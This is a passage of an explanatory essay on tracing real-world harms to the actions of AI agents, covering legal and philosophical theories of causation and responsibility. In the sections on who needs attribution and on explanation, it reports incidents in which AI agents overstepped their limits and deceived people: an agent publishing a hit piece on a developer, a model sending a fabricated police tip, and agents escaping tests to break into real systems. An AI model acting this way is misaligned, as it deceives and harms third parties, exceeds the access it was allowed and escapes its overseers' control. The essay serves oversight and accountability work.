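# Tracing real-world outcomes to the actions of AI agents

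## The three questions in tracing an outcome to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as placing orders, running code or sending messages, with limited human direction. Attribution means establishing that an agent acted, which agent it was and who ran it, and whether its action contributed to a real-world outcome. Regulators, investigators, courts and the staff of organisations that run agents, together called overseers, do this work. They draw on computer forensics, statistics and the law of evidence.

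An invented case shows the difficulty. An agent posts a report on an investors' forum that a battery maker has concealed a fire at its main plant, though there was no fire. Trading agents at several investment firms read the forum and sell the company's shares within minutes. The share price falls by a fifth before the market closes. The company's bank loan lets the lender demand early repayment if the company's market value drops below a set level, and the lender does so. To raise the cash, the company closes a production line and cuts 300 jobs.

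A regulator looking into the fall, or a worker who lost a job, has three questions to answer. Did an AI agent or a person write the post? If it was an agent, which one was it, and who ran it? Would the workers have lost their jobs without the post?

An overseer can answer any one of these questions without knowing the answers to the others. In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code for matplotlib, a widely used Python library. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that an agent wrote and posted the piece on its own, a 20% chance that the person running it ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. He points to 59 hours of continuous activity, and to long, researched posts that followed one another too quickly for a person to have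 written them. By his estimates, which are judgements and not calculations, there is a 95% chance that an agent was at work. Who ran it is still unknown, because the person behind the account came forward anonymously, with a story that Shambaugh calls unverifiable.

An overseer may also know who owns an account but not whether an agent was using it. Suppose the forum in the invented case holds a verified name and a payment record for the account that posted the report. Neither would show whether the owner typed the post or left an agent to do it. This doubt arises on a large scale at Moltbook, a social network built for agents. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Moltbook had more than 1.5 million registered agents in less than a week. Yet an early study from Tsinghua University, which Shambaugh cites, estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity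 there, though some of those humans may have been prompting an agent rather than typing the messages themselves.

A market analyst might come close to determining whether the post made a difference without knowing who or what wrote it. If the share price began to fall within a minute of the post, there was no other news about the company that day, and the shares of other battery makers held steady, the post probably caused the drop.

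In the reverse case, the actor is known but the action had no effect. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, sent a fabricated tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic was running the model itself, on example tasks at randomly chosen web pages, and reported the incident. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

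### Agents, models, operators and providers

Researchers define "agent" differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. A tool is a program that the system can call on, such as a web browser or a payment service. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, sets a stricter test with four parts. The system must work with little human oversight, break a broad goal into steps (in practice, by making at least three tool calls on its own), be able to change things on a computer and not merely converse, and cope with vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks. The choice of definition matters to an overseer because an agent that only trades shares in response to news meets Anthropic's definition but would fail the last part of the Index's test, and such agents do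 much of the damage in the invented case.

A model is the trained network inside the agent. By itself, it only turns an input into an output, usually text. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in software that runs a loop. The software sends the model a goal and a record of events so far. The model returns a next step, such as posting a message on a forum. The software carries out that step, adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back to the model. The loop repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it.

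The model doesn't need to keep anything from one request to the next, because each request includes the record. One model can therefore serve thousands of these loops at once, each with its own goal, record, passwords and owner, and for an investigator each loop is a separate agent. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so knowing which model wrote the false report would still leave an enormous number of candidate agents.

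Even within one test, naming the model is not enough to trace an outcome, because the same model can act differently from run to run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns 43 runs in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of the runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, but it did not do so in the other 34.

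A single agent can also run on more than one model. MJ Rathbun's owner switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

The operator is the person or organisation that starts an agent and gives it its task and permissions. The provider is the company that supplies the model or service the agent runs on. Anthropic was both when its model sent the tip to the Philadelphia police, but the operator and provider are usually different parties, and an agent can have more than one provider. With Breeze, a product of the software company HubSpot, a business fills in a template and decides what triggers the agent, HubSpot supplies the platform, and OpenAI supplies the model. Staufer and colleagues note that in such arrangements neither the platform's supplier nor the business can see or fully control what the other contributes.

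Providers often know less about the agents on their systems than outsiders might assume. When customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models, the company has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same agent session. If a model orders a financial trade, Anthropic cannot tell whether the trade went through or was part of a simulation. In the invented case, a provider might have the full text of the false report in its records without knowing that anyone had published it.

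### How widely agents act

Of the 30 products in the Index, 24 came out or gained major agent features in 2024 and 2025. For 21 of them, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the product tells users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI.

The kinds of tools people give agents have also changed. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) covers 177,436 tools and their downloads over 16 months. Tools that change something, rather than only read it, rose from 27% of downloads to 65%. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads, with some spread into financial transactions and cryptocurrency.

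Agents mostly use their tools for mundane tasks. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic found that nearly half were for software engineering and that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8%, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. Claude classified the calls without information about their later effects.

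AI agents are still rare on the open web. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, counted 9.8 million website visitors over 30 days and found that 0.2% were agents browsing on someone's behalf, while 44% were ordinary bots. Packer sells an agent-detection service, so has little reason to understate the number of agents. The figure is probably still low, because detectors miss agents they don't recognise, and a trading agent that sends its orders straight to an exchange never visits a web page. Agent traffic is also growing. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, reports data from the security company DataDome showing that it rose by 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026. For now, an overseer who knows only that a website visit took place should guess that it came from a person or an ordinary bot.

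### Explanation, prediction and blame

Attribution is separate from explaining a model's internal reasoning, though the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic had to do both after some of its models broke into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. It began by looking for the break-ins. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three, and that a set of transcripts missed by the scan contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. These searches established which runs had reached outside systems. Anthropic investigated separately why the models behaved as they did, and an overseer can often do without that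 explanation. For example, MJ Rathbun's operator claims not to know why the agent attacked Shambaugh, but the attack is on the public record.

Prediction is a separate question. Nine bad runs out of 43, or about 21%, give a tester good reason to expect trouble if the test is repeated unchanged. But the tester needs records of the runs to work out which of yesterday's runs sent a particular damaging request.

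Blame is the hardest of the three to keep separate, because people's sense of who caused something shifts with their sense of who is at fault. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read stories in which a human told an AI to hack bank accounts for profit, or an AI told a human to. When both had little autonomy, participants rated the human as the greater cause and more blameworthy, whether the human had given the instruction or carried it out. When both had a medium level of autonomy, participants gave the higher ratings to whichever had done the hacking. Participants were judging short written stories, and a trained investigator might do better. But when an overseer asks witnesses what "caused" a loss, they may well answer with who they think deserves the blame.

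### Who needs attribution, and for what

Anyone trying to stop an ongoing harm needs to find out quickly where the agent is running, or which account or password it is using. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, cites a Reuters report that the agent had been loose for a week before OpenAI noticed. A website can suspend an agent's account without learning who the operator is, but this doesn't stop the agent from acting elsewhere. Only the operator or a provider can shut the agent down. MJ Rathbun's operator left it running for six days after the attack, and Shambaugh could only ask for it to stop.

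Victims need attribution to repair the damage, so they mainly need to know what the agent touched. OpenAI's agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that government officials heard about it almost three months later. The Philadelphia police waited about as long to hear about the false tip. Anthropic discovered it after 72 days and took nine more to notify the department, which called the delay unacceptable. In the invented case, a quick correction could have reached the lender before it called in the loan.

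Learning from an incident requires less. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) withholds the names of the organisations involved and rates the real-world impact of the cases as minimal, but the lesson of the false tip is clear enough without a name or a victim. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and several other things, but not submitting forms. The UK AI Security Institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

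Punishing a company requires more than showing that its AI agent carried out an attack. The AI companies have disclosed that their models broke into other organisations, so nobody disputes whose agents they were. Even so, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some legal experts expect any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden, given how autonomous the attacks were and the lack of evidence that the companies designed the models to hack. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that accountability will depend on what the companies knew during development and what guardrails they had.

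Compensation depends most heavily on whether the action made a difference. The 300 workers in the invented case would have to name a defendant and show, to the court's standard, that they would have kept their jobs if the false report had never appeared. But the company may have been losing money for two years, and the lender may have wanted to end the loan anyway. Each investment firm can also argue that its agent sold only a small part of the shares, and that the price would have collapsed without those sales.

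## When an action counts as a cause

Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the action. The test works well for the false report in the invented case, because the trading agents would have had no reason to sell without it. It works less well for the firms that ran those agents, since each can argue that the others' sales would have led to the same outcome anyway.

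Suppose that the battery maker's share price crashes whenever traders sell 100,000 shares within an hour, and that agents A and B, which belong to different firms, each sell 100,000 in that hour. If A had not sold, B's sale would still have crashed the price, and the same goes for B. Neither sale passes the but-for test, so under that test no seller caused the crash. This is called overdetermination, which occurs when several causes are each enough to produce the outcome.

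Now suppose the exchange halts trading in a share as soon as its price crashes, and A's order arrives a moment before B's. A's order goes through, the price crashes, trading stops and B's order never executes. This is called preemption. A's sale alone caused the crash, yet it fails the but-for test, because B's order would have crashed the price if A had not sent one. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example with the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later.

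Overseers will probably see both patterns often, because agents that read the same news and run on the same few models are likely to do the same thing at nearly the same time.

### Lewis's counterfactual account

The philosopher David Lewis built a theory on the idea behind the but-for test in his 1973 paper "Causation". "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference", he wrote, meaning a difference from what would have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis starts from causal dependence. The crash depends on A's sale if there would have been no crash had A not sold. Lewis judges whether there would have been no crash by comparing possible worlds. There would have been none if some world in which A doesn't sell and the price holds is closer to the actual world than any in which A doesn't sell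 and the price still crashes.

The closest world normally has the same past as ours until just before the action in question. A lawyer for the workers therefore has to ask what would have happened if A had read the false report and not sold. The lawyer might instead argue that A would have stayed out of the market only if the report had never appeared, in which case B would have stayed out too and the price would have held. Lewis calls this backtracking and doesn't allow it.

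Lewis then defines a cause as the start of a chain of events, each of which depends on the one before. This definition solves some cases of preemption. Suppose B is watching the market and drops its plan to sell when it sees A's order. After that, the crash depends on A's order, which depends on A's decision to sell. A chain therefore runs to the crash from A's decision but not from B's plan.

The definition fails when B sends its order anyway and it arrives after A's. If A's order had vanished at any point on its way, B's would still have crashed the price. One could treat a crash at 10:00:00 and a crash at 10:00:01 as different events, so that the crash that occurred did depend on A's order. Lewis rejected this because it counts too many things as causes. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, for example, the victim's dinner would count as a cause of death.

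In 2000 Lewis proposed a theory of influence instead. A's order influences the crash if small changes to when or how A sends it would change when or how the price crashes. Small changes to B's order would make no difference, because trading has already stopped. Critics reply that sending B's order early enough would also have changed the crash, so Lewis needs a way to decide which changes are too large to count. This problem matters more for trading agents than for rock throwers, because when two orders arrive a millisecond apart, a tiny change in timing reverses their roles.

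Lewis thought overdetermination was a poor test of any theory of causation because people have no clear judgement about it. But when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, a judge must still decide whether the person who negligently lit one of them has to pay.

### The NESS test

In 1959, the legal scholars H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a test that handles the two fires. The law professor Richard Wright later refined it and called it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". To apply it, an overseer lists conditions that actually held and were together enough to produce the outcome. An action on the list is a cause if the other conditions would not be enough without it.

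In the overdetermination case, the list might contain A's sale and the fact that a sale of 100,000 shares was enough to crash the price. Together these conditions are sufficient for the crash, but not without A's sale, so A's sale is a cause. B's sale is also a cause, because the same reasoning applies to a list that contains B's sale instead of A's.

The test also covers contributions that are too small to do any harm alone. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case of 1904, 26 mill owners had each discharged sewage into a creek. The court found each discharge "merely nominal" but held that all the owners had caused the stench that ruined the plaintiff's land. No single discharge was necessary or sufficient to produce the stench. But an overseer can list just enough discharges to produce it, and each one is then necessary for the list to be sufficient. By the same reasoning, the agent's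 sales can count as a cause even if, as the investment firm says, it sold only a small part of the shares.

Fumerton and Kress (2001) reported in *Causation and the Law* that most scholars consider Wright's test an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. Wright (2021) wrote in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* that academics generally accept the test and that courts that know of it increasingly do too, though he is not a neutral judge of his own test.

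Preemption is harder for NESS to handle. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, discusses one of Wright's examples. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoning and the drinking together look sufficient for Pamela's death, and the drinking alone would not be, so Claire seems to be a cause. Wright answers that the list of conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern objects that the shorter list is already sufficient, because anyone who drinks a deadly poison will die, either from the poison or from something quicker.

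B's late order raises the same dispute. Once B sends it, a crash is certain, because either the order goes through and crashes the price or the price has already crashed. Wright would reply that B's order could crash the price only by going through, which it never did. That reply is right, but it depends on knowing how orders crash the price. Halpern objects that the NESS test has no formal way to state such knowledge.

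### The Halpern-Pearl definition

In 2001, Halpern and Judea Pearl, another computer scientist, published a definition based on an explicit model. The model has variables, which describe what happened, and structural equations, which give each variable's value in terms of others. To find out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, an overseer changes the variable for that agent's action and recalculates the rest.

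The model for overdetermination needs three variables. A is 1 if agent A sells and 0 if it doesn't, B does the same for agent B, and C is 1 if the price crashes. There is one equation:

- C = 1 if A = 1 or B = 1; otherwise C = 0

Halpern revised the definition in 2015. In that version, an action, or a set of actions, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: The action and the outcome both happened.
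- AC2: The outcome would not have happened if the action had been different and some set of other variables (possibly none) had stayed at their actual values.
- AC3: The cause has no superfluous parts. No smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

AC2 is the but-for test, except that it allows some facts to be held fixed as they actually were. AC3 excludes irrelevant details from the cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

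A's sale meets AC1, since A sold and the price crashed. But if A changes to 0, C stays at 1 because B is still 1, and holding B at its actual value doesn't change that. A's sale therefore fails AC2, and so does B's. The two sales together meet AC2, because C falls to 0 when both A and B are 0. They also meet AC3, since neither sale meets AC2 alone. The pair of sales is therefore the cause of the crash, and each sale is what Halpern calls part of a cause. He notes that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense.

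Preemption needs two more variables, because the model has to show whose order went through. Let A and B now stand for sending an order, and let FA and FB be 1 if A's order or B's order goes through. The equations are:

- FA = A
- FB = 1 if B = 1 and FA = 0; otherwise FB = 0
- C = 1 if FA = 1 or FB = 1; otherwise C = 0

Both agents sent orders and only A's went through, so the actual values are A = 1, B = 1, FA = 1, FB = 0 and C = 1. If A changes to 0 and no other variable is frozen, FA falls to 0, FB rises to 1 and the price still crashes, which is why A's order failed the but-for test. But AC2 allows the overseer to freeze FB at its actual value of 0. FA and FB are then both 0 and the price does not crash, so A's order is a cause of the crash. B's order is not a cause, because if B changes to 0, FA is still 1 and the price crashes whichever other variables the overseer freezes.

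Without FA and FB, this model would be the same as the overdetermination model and would give A and B the same verdict. Halpern concludes from this that anyone who claims one shooter rather than another killed the victim needs evidence that would have been different had the other bullet been fatal, such as the side where the fatal bullet entered. For two trading agents, that evidence is the exchange's record of which orders executed and when.

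The 2001 version was looser. It let an investigator set the other variables to values they never had, so a man who loaded a gun that nobody fired could count as a cause of a death from another gun. Any cause under the but-for test is also a cause under every version, so an overseer can try that test first and build a model only if it identifies no cause.

### Degree of responsibility

Under all these tests, an action either is a cause (or part of one) or is not, whether two agents sold or two thousand did. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) adds a degree of responsibility, which is 0 for an action that is not a cause and 1/(1+k) for one that is, where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that action. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch, making it 6 to 5, before any one of the remaining six could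 reverse the result. So k is 5, and each of the 11 voters has a degree of 1/6. In a 6 to 5 win, k is 0 and each of the winner's six voters has a degree of 1.

Suppose that ten agents each sell the same number of shares and that six such sales would have been enough to crash the price. If just one of the agents had not sold, the other nine sales would still have crashed it. An agent's sale becomes decisive only when exactly five others sell, which means that four of the other nine must not sell. So k is 4, and each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(1+4), or 1/5. In general, if n agents sell and t sales are enough, each agent's degree is 1/(n−t+1). With the threshold still at six, each agent's degree would be 1 if only six agents sold and 1/95 if a hundred did.

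These numbers don't have to add up to 1, so they aren't shares of the damage. Ten agents with scores of 1/5 have a total of 2, and six agents with scores of 1 have a total of 6. A court would have to rescale the scores before using them to divide compensation.

Halpern calls the formula naive, and an example with sales of very different sizes shows why. Suppose that selling 500,000 shares is enough to crash the price, and that one agent sells a million shares while another sells 100. If the large seller could have sold any amount, cutting its sale to 499,950 would make the small sale decisive. Because this takes only one change, the small seller gets a degree of 1/2, which is absurd. Halpern's suggested repairs include giving variables different weights and counting how many of the possible changes would make the action decisive. The second repair lowers the small seller's degree almost to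 0.

Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that someone could have expected before acting, given what they knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, for a trading firm, if A's operator thought there was an even chance that B would also sell 100,000 shares, A's expected degree of responsibility is the average of 1 and 1/2, or 3/4. An overseer can also base the calculation on what the operator should have known. Neither degree measures moral responsibility, because the definitions leave out the person's intentions and alternatives.

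### Variables, normality and omissions

Halpern doesn't claim to have proved that his definition is right, and he knows of no convincing way to do so. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account. It also derives twelve formal definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's latest definition. This equivalence is some reassurance that his choice is not arbitrary.

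A more practical worry is that the verdict depends on the modeller's choice of variables. In the overdetermination case, A and B shared the blame equally. Suppose we add a variable that is 1 if B sells and A doesn't, and say that the price crashes if A sells or the new variable is 1. The price crashes in exactly the same circumstances as before. But the new variable was actually 0, and an overseer can freeze it there. If A then doesn't sell, the price holds, so A's sale becomes a cause by itself and B's is no longer part of one. B's firm could use this model to argue that B's sale didn't cause the crash.

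Whether an action counts as a cause can also depend on which alternative actions were possible. Halpern imagines that company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it took 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are causes under the but-for test. If it took 50, the two are jointly the cause. If it took 80, only A is a cause under the 2015 definition. Under the earlier versions, B is also a cause if A could have dumped an intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms, but not if A could only have dumped 100 or nothing. Halpern thinks the law would typically count B as a contributor, and suggests that degrees of blame may handle the case better than a verdict on causation.

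Halpern regards the dependence on a model as a strength, because it makes people argue about which model fits the facts, as lawyers already do. That reply works only if there are limits on what counts as a fair model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several proposals, including that a model should have enough variables to capture the essential structure of the situation, and that adding more variables should not overturn its verdicts. The second proposal rules out a model of preemption that omits which order went through. It helps less with overdetermination, where the extra variable in B's favour shows how easily a verdict can flip. An overseer who reports that "A caused the crash" should therefore publish the model and say which reasonable changes to it would alter the result.

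Normality complicates the test because two situations can have identical equations and still seem to have different causes. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote, and the victim survives. The victim lives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, just as the price crashes if A sells or if B sells. Yet few people would call the antidote a cause of the victim's survival. To account for this, Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock rank possible worlds from more to less normal. The test may then use only worlds at least as normal as the actual one, which excludes the world where the assassin uses the poison and the bodyguard does nothing.

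Halpern concedes that a modeller could make any causal claim false by choosing a suitable ranking. He replies that norms come from sources outside the model, such as how often something happens, moral rules, conventions and the law. A seat belt that breaks can count as a cause of a death if it fell short of the legal standard, but if it met the standard and broke under extreme force, people blame the circumstances of the accident. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support in experimental psychology for Hart and Honoré's view that abnormality guides people's judgements of cause. The philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer accept that people judge this way but treat it as a bias, since alternatives to unusual events come to mind more easily. They also doubt that anyone can define "normal" precisely enough to settle cases.

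Their doubt applies especially to AI agents, whose norms are still unsettled. Trading agents routinely sell within seconds of bad news, so A's sale was statistically normal. If regulators required agents to check a report before trading on it, the same sale would violate a norm and become a stronger candidate for the cause, though nothing about the market would have changed. An overseer's report would be clearer if it stated separately what difference a sale made and what rule it broke.

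Norms also affect which omissions people call causes. If a gardener fails to water the plants and they die, most people call that failure a cause. They wouldn't say the same of the Queen, though the plants would also have lived if she had watered them. After the AI agent MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh, neither its operator nor the companies whose models it used stopped it straight away. By the but-for test, each of those failures might be a cause of anything harmful the agent did next.

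Lewis accepted that all such omissions are causes but said that most aren't worth mentioning. Other philosophers would leave the Queen out of the model because nobody takes seriously the possibility that she would water the plants. Halpern uses normality to decide which omissions count. If a hundred doctors fail to treat a patient, only the one assigned to the patient counts as a cause, because doctors don't normally treat other doctors' patients. MJ Rathbun's operator resembles the assigned doctor. The model companies are harder to classify because each had only a partial view of the agent and nobody has clearly assigned them the job of watching it.

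### Applying the definitions to artificial agents

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, applied these definitions to a standard model of group decisions, in which several agents act step by step under uncertainty and each sees only part of the situation. To do this, they converted the model into structural equations. In simulations, different definitions gave qualitatively different causes and changed how much responsibility each agent received. They also argue that a method for assigning responsibility should consider how many causes an agent took part in and whether it can manipulate its own degree of responsibility. Manipulation matters to regulators because, if a scoring rule is public, an operator could design agents to score well on it.

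Determining which actions are causes can take a lot of computation. AC2 allows an overseer to freeze any set of variables, and the number of possible sets doubles with each variable added, so thirty variables give more than a billion sets. Halpern proved that even checking whether a single action is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the more promising possibilities first, and then applies Chockler and Halpern's formula to the causes the search finds.

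Since 2025, much of the research has moved to teams of language-model agents, where developers want to know which agent made a task fail and at what step. The method in *Who Broke the System?* (2026) looks for the earliest step at which replacing the agent's action with an ideal one would have turned failure into success. This is a but-for test, but instead of carrying out the replacement, a language model reads the log and estimates which step qualifies. Human annotators often disagree about such cases, so there is no firm standard for checking the estimate. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) criticises earlier methods of this kind for low accuracy and often confusing symptoms with causes.

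That paper uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a result among those who produced it. The formula adds the agents one at a time, records what difference each makes when it joins, and averages over every possible order. The ten sellers would get 1/10 each. Because these shares add up to 1, the Shapley value is better suited to dividing damages than the degree of responsibility is. But it doesn't distinguish a crash that either of two sales was enough to cause from one that required both. Each seller gets 1/2 in both cases, whereas Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each seller 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

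An investigator can run the counterfactual instead of relying on a language model's guess. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats an agent's run as a set of structural equations. The software has the agent redo one step and lets the run continue. It repeats this because runs vary, and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. The developers tested the method on artificial cases with known causes, which is a sensible start but an easier test than a real failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) holds that attribution requires actually running the counterfactual, which is a reasonable demand for failures inside one company's software.

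In a market, an overseer can meet that demand only in part. Replaying agent A without the false report could show that A would not have sold, but not how everyone else would then have traded. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on agent teams, describes earlier work showing that much of an agent's effect can pass through the responses of other agents. The false report affected the price only through such responses, and the agents that responded belonged to several firms, each with its own records.

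## How attribution weakens as the chain grows

In the invented case, five links join the false report to the 300 lost jobs: the trading agents' sales, the fall in the share price, the lender's demand for repayment, the closure of the production line and the job cuts. Each extra link weakens the workers' claim in two ways. Investigators become less sure that every link held. Even if they are certain of every link, they may find that the report made little difference because something else could have ended the jobs.

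### Doubt about the links

Suppose an investigator is 90% sure that the report led the agents to sell, and 90% sure of each later link given that the earlier ones held. The probability that all five links held is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten such links, it would be about 35%. No single link looks weak, so someone who checks them one at a time can miss how doubtful the whole chain is.

The condition "given that the earlier ones held" matters because several links can depend on the same evidence. Suppose all five links rest on one leaked archive of messages that is 90% likely to be genuine, and nothing else about them is in doubt. An investigator who trusts the archive for the first link has to trust it for the rest, so the whole chain is 90% certain. Multiplying five figures of 90% would count the same doubt five times.

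Independent evidence about the end of the chain can restore confidence. The company's board minutes might record that the production line was profitable and that the directors closed it only to repay a loan that the lender had called in after the fire story. If such minutes are ten times as likely to exist when the chain held as when it didn't, they raise the probability of a five-link chain from 59% to 94%, and of a ten-link chain from 35% to 84%. But the minutes would add very little if they weren't independent, for example if the directors were repeating a newspaper's account of the price fall that the investigator had already relied on. The job cuts alone are also weak evidence, because a company that has lost money for two years might well have cut jobs anyway.

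Even if one link in the chain is wrong, the report may still have caused the job losses. Customers might have cancelled orders after reading about the fire, and the lost orders might have led to the job losses even if the lender had never acted. The 59% is the investigator's confidence in one route from the report to the job losses, and there may be others.

### How the difference shrinks

Now suppose the investigator knows exactly how each event affects the next. The table gives invented figures for a shortened chain that starts with the false report.

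| Event | Chance if the previous event happened | Chance if it did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share price falls by a fifth | 85% | 5% | 80 points |
| The lender demands repayment | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| The company cuts the jobs | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

If each event affects later ones only through the next event in the table, the differences multiply. The product of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 is 0.16, so the report raised the chance of job cuts by 16 percentage points, from 35% to 51%. Although every link is fairly strong, the company would have had a 35% chance of cutting the jobs without the report. Better records would not change that, because the investigator in this example already has no doubts.

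A difference in probability can only shrink or stay the same along a chain like this one, because no link can change the probability of the next by more than 100 percentage points. The size of the harm can still grow, since a post that took seconds to write can lead to 300 people losing their jobs.

### Causes of causes

The workers' lawyer might argue that the report caused the job losses because it caused the sales, the sales caused the price fall, and so on down the chain. This assumes that causation is transitive, meaning that if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first also causes the third. Causation is transitive in Lewis's theory because he defined a cause as the start of a chain of dependent events.

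The philosopher Ned Hall proposed a counterexample to the transitivity of causation, and Hitchcock then analysed it with structural equations. A boulder falls towards a hiker, who sees it coming, ducks and survives. Without the fall, the hiker would not have ducked, and without ducking, the hiker would have died. So the fall caused the ducking, and the ducking caused the survival. Yet it seems absurd to call the fall a cause of the survival, since the hiker would have been in no danger without it.

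Lewis accepted this kind of verdict. He thought people resist it because they confuse what caused one particular outcome with what generally causes such outcomes. Falling boulders are generally bad for hikers, but this one made a hiker duck, which saved the hiker's life. Lewis's defence keeps the theory simple but creates a serious problem for an overseer, who would have to list every averted threat among the causes of the safety that followed.

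The Halpern-Pearl definition lets an investigator freeze some facts while changing others. At first, it agrees with common sense that the boulder's fall is not a cause of the hiker's survival. Let F be 1 if the boulder falls, D be 1 if the hiker ducks and S be 1 if the hiker survives. The hiker ducks only if the boulder falls, and dies only if it falls and the hiker does not duck. If F changes to 0, the hiker survives whether or not D stays frozen at 1.

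The verdict changes if the model includes one more variable, B, which is 1 if the boulder comes within a metre of the hiker's head. An investigator can freeze B at 1 and change F to 0. The hiker then gets no warning, doesn't duck and dies, so the fall counts as a cause of the hiker's survival. This test requires imagining a boulder that never fell but is somehow about to hit someone, and an overseer can reasonably refuse to take that seriously. Still, Hall's case is a less decisive objection to transitivity than it first appears, because it depends on leaving out a variable that describes something real.

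Under any of these theories, an overseer has to compare the first event directly with the last, as well as checking each link. Suppose the battery maker had answered the false report within an hour with photographs of an undamaged plant, and its shares had recovered by the end of the week. The report caused the denial, and the denial caused the recovery, but nobody would say that the report caused the shares to end the week at their usual price.

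One event can cause a second, and the second a third, without the first causing the third. This can also happen when the two links involve different alternatives to the second event. Suppose a fault at one exchange leads an agent to send a large sell order to a second exchange, and the order crashes the price. The fault explains why the agent sent the order to the second exchange instead of the first. But the crash happened because the agent sent the order at all, and the price would have crashed on either exchange, so the fault did not cause the crash.

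Joining links is safe when each event either happens or doesn't, would not have happened without the one before, and affects the outcome only through the one after. The lawyer's argument works if the workers can show all of that, but usually they can show only that each event made the next more likely.

### The probability of necessity

When the evidence is about likelihoods, the workers' question is about the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an outcome that followed an action would not have occurred without it. *Answering Causal Queries at Layer 3 with DiscoSCMs* (2023) points out that lawsuits often depend on this probability. It differs from the chance that an action will do harm. If false reports raise the risk of job cuts from 0.1% to 1%, they rarely lead to cuts, but at least nine in ten of the cuts that follow them would not have happened otherwise.

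Nobody can observe the same company both with and without a false report, so no experiment measures this probability directly. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013, first presented in 2000) worked out how precisely ordinary data can determine it.

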